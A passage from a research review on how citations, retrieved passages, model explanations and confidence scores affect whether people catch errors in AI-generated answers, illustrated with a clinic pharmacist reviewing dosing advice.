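| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, main experiment | 308 online participants | Opening at least one link | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, think-aloud study | 16 participants | Opening a link | 63.8% |
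| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 undergraduates | Hovering or clicking | Below 25% for each, on every system |

The student study is too small to give a reliable rate, and it recorded only mouse activity, so it would have missed anyone who read a visible web address without using the mouse. Some of the unopened sources may also not have needed opening, since people can recognise a correct answer from what they already know.

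None of the measures in the table tests whether the reviewer looked for a newer edition, so a pharmacist could score 100% on all of them and still approve withdrawn advice.

### Trust in answers with random or broken links

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw citations that linked to the top Google results for the finished answer, so even these "valid" citations were pages found afterwards rather than sources GPT-4 had used. Others saw unrelated links taken from other participants' questions.

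Answers with citations received higher trust ratings than answers without, and five citations did no better than one. The abstract says that the increase "held true even when the citations were random", but the main text gives less support for this. Answers with random citations scored significantly lower than answers with valid ones. The main text compares random citations directly with no citations only for answers whose citations people checked, and the average trust ratings there, 7.55 and 7.73, were not significantly different.

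The effect of an unchecked random citation is less clear. Before hovering, participants saw the same number whether the address behind it was valid or random, so an unchecked random citation should raise trust as much as a valid one. Trust was lower overall with random citations than with valid ones, which may be due to chance, to the few answers people checked, or to carry-over between questions. Each participant got only one kind of citation, so someone who found an irrelevant address on the second question may have trusted all the later answers less without checking again.

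Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested invalid links on a much larger scale, in a preregistered experiment with 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants saw answers to questions on nine subjects, including gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Some people saw the answers without references, and others saw them with links that the researchers randomly made valid or invalid. The invalid links included broken and invented ones. Participants then rated the answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and said whether they would share it with a friend.

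Links raised both trust and willingness to share, and their validity made no difference. Participants could click the links, and those who saw references clicked more and spent more time on the answers than those who saw none, but this extra engagement didn't lower the ratings of answers with bad links. Perhaps too few people opened the bad links to affect the average, or those who did blamed a dead link on the website rather than on the answer.

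Links significantly raised trust in answers about AI and jobs, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation, but not in answers about the other six subjects. Some unevenness is to be expected when researchers divide a sample by topic. The answers were worded the same whether their links were valid or invalid, so participants who trusted an answer with a dead link did not necessarily believe anything false. The experiment shows that people trusted answers more for having links and took little account of where the links led.

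### When sources helped people reject wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured how people responded to wrong answers, with more encouraging results. In August 2024, each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (the answer is no). Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. All the sources were real and relevant, and tended to be accurate.

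| What came with Theta's answer | Participants agreed when Theta was right | Participants agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and increased agreement with right ones by about six. Explanations increased agreement with both. In the first row, people followed Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

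The second and fourth rows are the most relevant to a retrieval tool, because generated text normally includes the supporting details that counted as an explanation in this study. Adding sources to an explained answer lowered agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%, which is a useful improvement, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers.

A designer might conclude that a tool should show sources without explanations. The best choice depends on how often the tool is right. If it is right with probability $a$, the share of questions that people answer correctly is

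$$0.734a+0.318(1-a)$$

with sources only, and

$$0.799a+0.231(1-a)$$

with both. The two are equal when $a$ is about 0.57, so for any tool that is right more often than that, people answer more questions correctly with explanations and sources. But they also let more errors through. Among 1,000 answers from a tool that is right 95% of the time, people would accept about 34 of the 50 wrong answers with sources only and 38 with both. They would reject about 253 right answers with sources only and 191 with both. This assumes that people treat a very accurate tool as they treated Theta, and they would probably question it less.

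Sources also made people more confident. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although only 31.8% of those answers were correct.

When Theta was wrong, people usually gave the wrong answer even after opening a source. Those who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when sources were available but unopened and 19.5% when there were none. People may have missed the relevant line, or may have opened a page that didn't settle the question, as the researchers could not check every statement in the sources. This fits Lyell and Coiera's point about verification complexity, since a link helps people reach a page but doesn't help them interpret it.

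### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it. They wanted to study AI advisers that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff, but found few direct studies, so they reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for similar tasks. They classified all 18 as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining doubt. When people rely less on wrong answers, researchers often assume that they became more sceptical or checked more, without measuring either.

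Two of the studies they review show why that assumption can be wrong. Liu and colleagues studied 77 people using a chatbot with planted misinformation, and found that those who over-relied on it the most typically accepted false statements despite hesitating. Spearing and colleagues found that discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources help because they make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation can make an answer seem complete without doing so.

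Given this distinction, the experiments on citations conflict much less. Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust, as did Li and Aral. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that sources made people more confident and also less likely to follow Theta's mistakes. Theirs was the only one of the three studies to measure whether people adopted wrong answers. A rise in trust ratings therefore doesn't by itself show that people are making worse decisions.

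The quality of the links matters too. Participants in the study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues could open a real, relevant page and find that Theta was wrong. The researchers warn that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help and might even do harm by making the answer look more trustworthy. None of the three experiments combined a wrong answer, a bad link and a decision that depended on the answer.

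The questions also differed. A reader can settle the question about Brazil with one page that gives two population figures, but no single page can settle some of the questions Li and Aral included, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. A valid link helps readers less with such a question, so they lose less when the link is invalid. Ding and colleagues let people ask whatever they liked, and people rated answers to factual questions as more trustworthy than other answers, perhaps because they already knew some of the facts.

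In the dosing example, the favourable result applies most clearly to the inflated recommendation, because the guideline's wording contradicts the tool, much as Theta's sources contradicted its mistakes. But a pharmacist who opens an outdated guideline that matches the tool's advice may become more confident in that advice. The experiment is good evidence that real sources can help people notice misrepresentation, but it didn't test sources that share the answer's error.

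### Whether checking lowers trust or distrust leads to checking

Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. They suggest that sceptical people were more likely to check, but people rated their trust after they could check the citations, so seeing an irrelevant web address may have lowered some people's trust.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues recognise both possibilities in their results. Participants who opened a source rated Theta's justification at 4.58 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.08 when they didn't. Checking whether the answers were correct helps to separate the two possibilities. People opened sources about equally often for right and wrong answers, so they weren't doing it because they could sense which answers were wrong. Without an explanation, the rates were 28.2% for right answers and 27.9% for wrong ones, and with an explanation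 they were 25.0% and 22.1%.

The difference in ratings was 0.25 points for right answers (5.04 against 5.29) and 0.79 for wrong ones (4.08 against 4.87). If earlier distrust explained the whole difference, we'd expect the two gaps to be about the same. The larger gap suggests that people marked Theta down after finding a source that contradicted it. The smaller gap is more consistent with earlier distrust, though a disappointing source could also explain it. Earlier distrust and contradictory sources probably both lowered ratings. This evidence is only suggestive because people chose whether to click.

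In contrast, Li and Aral found that participants who trusted the generated answers more also clicked more, though they spent less time on those answers. Some may have clicked because they were interested in the subject rather than because they doubted the answer. People may also open a source briefly, just to confirm that it exists. An organisation therefore can't tell from click records why a reviewer opened a source or how carefully they read it.

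Participants in the study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues clicked on sources at similar rates for right and wrong answers, and they opened no source for three quarters of the wrong answers that had them. Reviewers who open a source only when something feels wrong may therefore miss errors. A pharmacist may have better instincts about a dose than a member of the public has about population statistics, but a superseded dose that was standard advice for years is unlikely to feel wrong.

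### How far the results apply to professionals

Prolific participants had little to lose from a mistake. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues paid them $3.75 for about 15 minutes, and Ding and colleagues paid $2 for a task with a median time of 17 minutes. A reviewer who approves a wrong dose may harm a patient and be held responsible, so $L$ in the inequality is much larger. Professionals also know more about the subject, so they can notice errors and read sources more easily. Li and Aral found that links raised trust more among people with less education, so the effect on professionals may be smaller.

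On the other hand, a reviewer may see hundreds of answers from the same tool, most of them reliable, and have only a few minutes for each. The participants in these experiments had no such history with the system, and nobody was waiting for them to finish. The public's behaviour doesn't show which influence will be stronger.

Studies of clinicians show that expertise and responsibility do not remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The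 product was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't estimate how often radiologists make errors in practice.

Some evidence comes from real patient care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% of the cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

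These findings bear on citations because the radiologists had the image and the clinicians could look at the heart tracing, so neither group needed to follow a link to reach the evidence. Checking still required the effort of interpreting that evidence independently, and placing a guideline excerpt beside each claim would leave much of that effort in place.

The errors were far less frequent in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images before seeing an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an incorrect AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In another 29, the AI's estimate led them to correct a mistake.

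The 7% isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' results because it is a share of all assessments made with AI advice, whereas the radiologists' figures cover only cases with wrong suggestions. Committing to an estimate first may also have protected the pathologists, and might help reviewers too. The reversals stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the pressure appeared to make the resulting errors larger. This only partly supports the attention account.

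Trials with language models have produced mixed results, and *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In the same group's 2025 trial on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that diagnosis improved whether doctors received the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. The 2024 result suggests that professionals sometimes ignore good advice, so making reviewers more suspicious in general could cause errors as well as prevent them.

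Other trials looked at what happens when the advice is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when a language model misled them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With it, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. The participants who saw Theta's sources could also become surer of a wrong answer.

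These trials show how clinicians respond to an AI's advice, but they weren't designed to isolate the effect of a citation. A randomised evaluation in uro-oncology addresses that effect more directly. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) cites this evaluation, whose title refers to "enhancing clinicians' trust" through transparent source attribution. Greater trust would help clinicians who wrongly dismiss sound answers, but it would help a reviewer only if they could still tell which answers deserved it.

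The court records that Demir reported include filings that misused real authorities. Anyone who opened one of these authorities could have compared it with the filing, and a lawyer who signs a filing has the training and the duty to do so. Some of these filings may have come from people without a lawyer. The records show that the risk of sanctions doesn't always prevent the error, but they don't show how many lawyers never opened the authority and how many misread it.

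## Which checking aids help reviewers catch errors

After opening a source, the reviewer still has to find the right lines and interpret them. Tool makers try to reduce that work by putting an aid beside the claim, which can be the whole document, a few retrieved passages, a highlighted quotation, a model's explanation of why the claim is right, or only the model's verdict and its confidence. The aids later in this list give the reviewer less to read and leave more of the judging to a model.

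The most useful figure for comparing these aids is the error detection rate, the share of faulty claims that reviewers reject or correct. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because reviewers may catch twice as many errors with one aid as with another that gives nearly the same accuracy.

### The full document, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared three aids on the same answers. They recruited 162 Americans through Prolific and gave each 15 answers to check, five from each of three articles about threatened animals. The answers stated where a study took place, which digital technology it used, what threatens the animal, what the study found and what its authors recommend. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. The researchers had a model write "plausible but incorrect" versions, then edited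 them to resemble the right ones in format and detail. For example, one wrong answer placed a Scottish study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Alberta, Canada.

Participants, in three groups of 54, marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The first group had the full article as a searchable PDF. The second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, a standard formula for ranking text by shared words. The third read a language model's explanation and was told that "a different AI" would check the answer.

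| | Full PDF | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The times cover correct judgements only. The differences in time were statistically significant, but those in accuracy were not. People with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were right (third row). A manager who saw only the first two rows would miss this problem and might well choose the explanation, because it took little more than half as long as the PDF and accuracy was about five points lower.

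### The detection rates behind similar accuracy

Accuracy and acceptance together are enough to work out how many errors each group caught. Let $h$ be the share of right answers that people accepted and $d$ the share of wrong answers that they rejected. With 30% of the answers wrong, accuracy $A$ and acceptance $P$ are

$$A=0.7h+0.3d,\qquad P=0.7h+0.3(1-d).$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $d$, and adding them gives $h$:

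$$d=\frac{A-P+0.3}{0.6},\qquad h=\frac{A+P-0.3}{1.4}.$$

For the explanation group, $d$ is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 40%.

| | Full PDF | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected ($d$) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted ($h$) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

These rates are approximate because 30% is an average. If the true share of wrong answers was 28% or 32%, the rates would change by about two percentage points. They are consistent with the study's own comparison of accuracy on the wrong answers alone, in which the explanation group did significantly worse than both the passages group (by 1.78 standard deviations) and the PDF group (by 1.18).

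Overall accuracy obscures this difference because it treats a missed error and a needless rejection as equally bad. Out of 100 answers, people with explanations would miss about 18 errors and reject one right answer, making 19 mistakes in total. People with passages would miss six errors and reject 11 right answers, making 17. The totals are close, but if the answers were drug doses, the 12 additional errors missed with explanations could harm patients, while the ten additional rejections with passages would mostly waste time.

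People who read explanations were as sure of their judgements as everyone else, so their confidence did not reveal any errors they missed. They rated the explanation as no more trustworthy than the other groups rated the PDF or the passages, but they trusted the AI that had written the answers more than those groups did. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accept many answers may conclude that the system is accurate, and then examine its next answers less critically.

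The explanations were biased towards approval because the researchers had told a fairly small model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. Asking it neutrally whether the article supported the answer would probably have exposed more of the errors. The 40% is therefore a reason to be wary of explanations that defend an answer, which a tool is likely to produce when it explains its own text. The analysis also left out articles for which participants had mostly not opened the aid. In ordinary use, where many people leave sources closed, detection could be lower with any of the three aids.

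### If one answer in ten is wrong

Few organisations would use a tool that gets 30% of its answers wrong. Suppose instead that 10% are wrong and that people accept and reject answers at the same rates as before. The share of accepted answers that are still wrong is then

$$\frac{0.1(1-d)}{0.1(1-d)+0.9h}.$$

For 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, the results are as follows.

| | Full PDF | Three passages | Model's explanation |
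|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 26 | 19 | 60 |
| Right answers rejected | 82 | 143 | 17 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 3.1% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 89% | 84% | 92% |

Reviewers now have the highest overall accuracy with the explanation, although they miss more than twice as many errors with it as with either alternative. Right answers have become so common that accepting nearly all of them raises accuracy more than missing most of the wrong ones lowers it. An organisation that ranked the three aids by accuracy on a realistic sample would therefore pick the explanation, even though its reviewers catch the fewest errors with it.

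The passages also create extra work, since somebody has to recheck 143 sound answers. If each recheck against the full document took 45.8 seconds, this would add less than two hours to a review that had taken about nine. That is a modest amount of extra time for catching about 40 more errors than with explanations, provided that reviewers don't mostly repeat their first mistake when they recheck.

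Assuming that the rates carry over is probably too generous. Reviewers who rarely see errors tend to become less watchful, so they may catch a smaller share when only 10% of the answers are wrong. The percentages of accepted errors would then be higher for all three aids, and the gap between the aids could grow or shrink.

### Answers that draw on several parts of a text

People with passages did well overall, but less so when the answer combined information from different parts of the article. Irons and colleagues split the answers into simple ones, such as the study's location, and synthesised ones, such as a list of threats or a summary of the main finding. For simple answers, the three groups were about equally accurate. For synthesised answers, people with the full PDF were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages,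 but that difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The likely reason is that three paragraphs may not contain all the evidence. If an article mentions habitat loss near the beginning, predators in the middle and wet springs at the end, a reader of the whole article can confirm all three. The search for passages also used the answer's own words, so it would tend to find text about the threats the answer names and could easily miss one the answer leaves out. People with passages accepted fewer synthesised answers than people with the PDF, perhaps because they preferred to reject what they couldn't fully confirm.

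The researchers had not planned this comparison as a main test, so it needs repeating. It still suggests that the clinic could give reviewers different amounts of the source for different checks. A short passage may be enough to check that the guideline allows 20 mg, but a pharmacist approving a summary of everything that rules out drug D should have the whole guideline open.

### Evidence with and without the model's conclusion

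Irons and colleagues use older research on automation to explain the contrast between passages and explanations. People usually perform better when a machine gathers information for them, but when it also recommends a decision, they become less able to notice its mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a very similar idea at Google DeepMind by showing different groups different parts of one model's output.

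Their task was to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were true, using the web rather than one fixed source. The assisting model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence. Its confidence was the share of properly formatted runs that agreed with the most common verdict, so 60% agreement meant a confidence of 0.60.

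Nine groups of about 72 people each saw different combinations of this material, and a tenth group of about the same size worked without it. The main comparison covers 280 sentences for which the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The model's verdict was right for only 60.5% of them, so reviewers had good reason not to follow it. The table gives the share of judgements that people got right.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
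|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is calculated from the others as (69.8 − 0.605 × 86) / 0.395. The reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the model was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Showing the quotations without the conclusion was the only aid that significantly raised accuracy on the whole set. Search results without the selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%), though people spent the longest on them.

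In this study, confidence scores did not help people recognize when to be careful. People who saw the model's verdict and confidence score without any reasoning did significantly worse on cases the model got wrong than people who saw none of these. Accuracy on those cases was also lower when people saw only the verdict, but that difference could be due to chance.

Warnings and money did not stop people from following the model's mistakes either. Warnings appeared in several places on the screen, saying that the material could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus worth an hour's pay to anyone who got at least 80% right, and people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still followed the model's mistakes. Higher pay had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but it didn't here.

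### Arguments for both sides

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which predates these models, found the same pattern. In the study, 80 crowd workers judged claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Workers who read an explanation by ChatGPT judged 74% of the claims correctly and took about a minute for each. Those who read ten Wikipedia paragraphs got 73% right and took two and a half minutes. On claims where the explanation reached the wrong conclusion, however, workers who read it got only 35% right, compared with 54% for those who read the paragraphs and 49% for those with no help. Showing workers both the explanation and the paragraphs was not significantly better than showing the paragraphs alone.

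Si and colleagues also tried contrastive explanations, in which the model generates one argument that the claim is true and another that it is false. This reduced over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than with the Wikipedia paragraphs. One difficulty is that the model also has to generate an argument for the wrong side. For the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, the argument that it was false was that Neptune has 14.

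Jain and colleagues found a similar result with a newer model. Showing people two opposing arguments did not lead them to follow the model's mistakes, but their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided people. The display contained twice as much text as any other, and people may have stopped reading. Reading two arguments per claim would slow down a reviewer with hundreds of claims to approve and leave them just as unsure.

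*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring how well a model's justification helps people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This is a better target than how many readers agree with the justification or like it. By that standard, a justification that raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally would get no credit.

### When practice makes the aid unnecessary

Most of these participants were new to the task, while a pharmacist may review the same tool's output for years. Jain and colleagues ran a later round with people from the same pool, many of whom had become more practised at checking facts. On the low-confidence sentences, unaided people got 74.1% right, up from 67.3%. The quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the full output, including reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

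An aid that helps new staff may therefore be useless or harmful to experienced ones, and the results of a test run when the clinic bought the tool may not hold a year later. The evidence is limited because the participants were practised crowd workers, not professionals working in their own field. *VArify* (2026), which presents an interface for checking answers about food science, cites a related finding that experts in knowledge graphs (facts stored as networks of linked items) could over-trust wrong answers when a helpful-looking diagram accompanied them.

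### Sending only doubtful claims to people

Reviewers could save much more time if a model handled the easy cases and they checked only the rest. Jain and colleagues tried this on all 1,918 of their sentences. They accepted the model's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62, and used the majority rating from several people for each of the other 280 sentences.

The model alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People working without it were less accurate, even by majority vote, for which the paper gives 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another. Combining the two gave 89.3%. The gain came from the doubtful sentences, on which people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. On the 1,638 sentences that it kept, the model must have been right about 92.4% of the time, since

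$$\frac{1638\times0.924+280\times0.713}{1918}\approx0.893.$$

When the people also had the search results and quotations, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. The quotations may not account for the whole increase, because some of these people had already taken part in earlier rounds. In the later round, the combined accuracy reached 90.3% with practised people who had no aid. The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they then used for scoring, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy.

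This is an improvement over people or the model alone for an organisation that wants the best average rating. For someone who has to answer for every sentence, it also matters where the remaining mistakes are. The model was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, or one in 13, and no reviewer would have seen those mistakes. They make up roughly three quarters of all the mistakes left in the best version.

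Confidence could still help decide which claims a reviewer reads first or most slowly. It is a weak reason to let a claim skip review, particularly if the model measures only how well the claim matches the corpus. In the clinic, such a model would probably assign very high confidence to the sentence that repeats the outdated guideline word for word, and the pharmacist would never see that sentence if high-confidence claims skipped review.

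### Evidence in the same window

The quotations can only help people who read them, and in the experiments on citations most people left the links closed. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) put the evidence on the same screen instead. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two evidence documents that opened with a click. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. All participants decided whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

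The participants opened far more evidence than those in the link studies. Sixty-four percent of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened either. Not having to visit another website probably helped, but these participants also had up to five minutes per claim, a task that was explicitly about checking, and explanations that referred to the documents.

Giving people an explanation made them less thorough. Without one, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they used the AI's prediction. Overall, people used it 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong.

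Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have the evidence at hand. Their result supports a narrower claim, because every group saw the AI's verdict and certainty. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding an explanation to a verdict, not the effect of the verdict itself. The explanations also quoted or summarised the documents, which made it easier to notice when an explanation didn't match its source. One participant reported finding errors in the AI's logic that way.

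Subtracting the 35.7% from 100% doesn't give an error detection rate either. People who chose "do more research" may have found the mistake or only felt unsure, and the same choice was common when the AI was right. In a review with no time for further research, some of those unsure people would have had to approve the claim.

### Links from phrases to source text

Even with a long source document open, a reviewer can miss the one line that matters. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) addressed this by linking phrases in a summary to the source phrases behind them. Hovering over part of the summary highlights the matching source text beside it. GPT-4 wrote the summary, split it into claims and looked for the source text of each one. A claim without a highlight may have no basis in the source, and the link from an invented detail may lead to a passage that contradicts it.

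Twenty people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family council, tested the links by answering questions about medical notes. Some summaries of the notes contained real errors by GPT-4, and the questions about these summaries required people to notice where the summary and the note disagreed. People answered 12.5% of these questions correctly without links and 70% with them, and they were also faster with links. For summaries that doctors had already verified, the rise from 75% to 90% was not statistically significant.

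The effect is very large, but the sample is small. If each person answered two of the questions about faulty summaries with links and two without, as the design implies, the percentages correspond to 28 and 5 correct answers out of 40. The questions also directed people to the faulty part of the summary, a hint that reviewers normally don't have. The links clearly helped people resolve a disagreement once they had reason to look there, but it is unknown how many errors people would have found in an ordinary read-through.

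The links can be wrong too. Doctors checked 159 of them and found 129 completely correct, 18 with slight differences in meaning and 12 incorrect. Some led to only one of two relevant sentences, which could make a reviewer think a qualification was missing or overlook one that the source contains. Careful checking is slow even for a short text. Doctors typically took 10 to 25 minutes to verify a 150-word summary of a 300-word note, along with its links. A tool advertised as cutting this to a few seconds probably omits part of the check.

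In the study of *VizCopilot* (2025), a prototype workplace chatbot that displays its source files as a visual map, participants checked less when a request seemed simple, and they were often wrong about that. Some distrusted the generated summaries meant to help them check, and one asked for "exactly the file" that held the answer. Once participants reached a file, they wanted more help reading it closely, such as highlighted keywords.

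Highlighting can also change how people feel about a text without making them check it more thoroughly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, gave 26 creative professionals a writing tool that quoted from climate documents. In one version, a program compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green, yellow or red, and clicking the quotation opened the document at the relevant passage. The other version had only numbered citation badges.

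The researchers examined all 84 quotations with yellow or red lines and found that 79 were wrong, mostly invented or attributed to the wrong source. With the colours, people trusted the tool more and hovered over quotations and badges about 21 times each, compared with three or four times without them. They did not open significantly more source documents. Xu and colleagues describe the extra hovering as engagement in verification, but they did not measure whether people kept fewer false quotations in their scripts. A green line means only that the quoted words appear in the document, and those words may not support the whole claim.

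### What a matching source cannot reveal

The colours had another effect that the researchers do not discuss. The 26 participants hovered over the numbered badges about 90 times in total with the plain version, but only 30 times with the coloured version, where their other 525 hovers were on the underlines. Hovering over a badge showed the document's organisation, type and year, so the colours seem to have drawn attention to whether the words matched and away from details that could reveal an old or unsuitable source. Participants did find such problems in the collection, including outdated documents and little material on the Global South.

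None of these experiments tested whether people can tell that a source is out of date or doesn't fit the case. In the CSIRO experiment, an answer was right if it agreed with the article, and in the test of linked phrases, if it agreed with the medical note. Warren and colleagues left out the names of their sources so that people's opinions of them wouldn't affect the results, and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants still asked for the names, and some took statistics in the text as a sign of credibility, though outdated guidelines can contain statistics too.

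The DeepMind study comes closest to testing whether reviewers can judge if sources are current. Its participants judged whether a sentence was true and could search the web, where they might have found a newer document. The analysis did not separate sentences that had once been true from those that had always been false, so it doesn't show whether the quotations helped participants catch the outdated ones.

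The pharmacist could catch the inflated recommendation using any one of the full document, a passage or a link. But if all three lead to the clinic's old edition, none of them will show that there is a new one. An aid that showed which edition is in force and when somebody last checked would be more useful for that.

The choice of aid may matter more for the patient with poor kidney function, because three passages chosen for their similarity to a sentence about doses would probably omit the guideline's statement of which patients it covers. The full document could therefore have a larger advantage over the passages for judging applicability than it had for the articles about threatened animals, but only if the pharmacist reads beyond the dosing section.

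## How to organise the review

In the experiments on checking aids, participants usually saw one answer at a time and gave one verdict on it. An organisation also has to decide which answers people should review in full, what to ask about each one, and who takes over when a reviewer is unsure. Suppose the clinic's tool now writes 100 prescribing answers a week and one pharmacist has to approve them all. Researchers have tested few of the clinic's possible procedures with professional reviewers, so much of the evidence is indirect.

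### Choosing which answers get a full review

In a full review, the pharmacist opens the source, looks for a newer edition and compares the guideline's scope with the patient. If that takes ten minutes, reviewing 100 answers a week takes nearly 17 hours. The clinic could reserve full review for answers that might do serious harm and check the rest more quickly. The pharmacist would then have time to check the riskiest answers properly, but would miss more errors in the others.

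*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 users of AVA, an assistant that answers policy questions from World Bank reports. Most described checking citations selectively, typically when a claim was surprising, counterintuitive or numerical. Checking numbers is sensible, but a reviewer who relies on surprise can miss a familiar dose that is out of date. The clinic's rule should therefore use features that don't depend on the pharmacist's suspicion, such as whether the answer states a dose or the patient has a condition that guidelines often exclude. The model's confidence is a poor substitute for these features, for the reasons given earlier.

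The clinic also needs to review a random sample of the lighter group in full, or it will never learn whether its rule works. If a sample of $n$ answers contains no faults, the upper 95% limit on the share of faulty answers is

$$1-0.05^{1/n},$$

which is about 3% for 100 answers. That assumes the pharmacist catches every fault in the sample. If they catch only 60%, the limit rises to about 5%.

### Asking three questions instead of one

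A single "approve" button lets a pharmacist who has confirmed the wording also approve the edition and its scope without considering either. The clinic could instead ask three questions: does the passage say this, is this edition in force today, and does the guideline cover this patient? It should accept "can't tell", because a reviewer who has to choose between yes and no will sometimes guess.

The closest experiment gives this idea limited support. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked claims that combined several facts, with advice from an AI. One claim was that the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty, that it extends the multilateral trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization is a party to it. Some participants went through the facts one at a time, with documents for each, before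 judging the whole claim, while others judged it in one step.

Going step by step helped when the AI's advice was misleading, but it did not improve accuracy overall. People who gave the steps little thought could also reject good advice. The researchers then asked some participants to rate how useful each document was, to encourage more careful reading. Those participants did worse, probably because the extra question added to an already heavy mental load.

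He and colleagues split claims into facts, whereas the clinic would split one approval into different kinds of judgement, so the results may not apply to the clinic. They are still a reason to keep the questions few and factual. To answer "Which edition is in force?", the pharmacist has to check the publisher's website. A question of opinion, such as "How useful was this guideline?", wouldn't expose any of the three faults in the dosing example.

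### Deciding before seeing the answer

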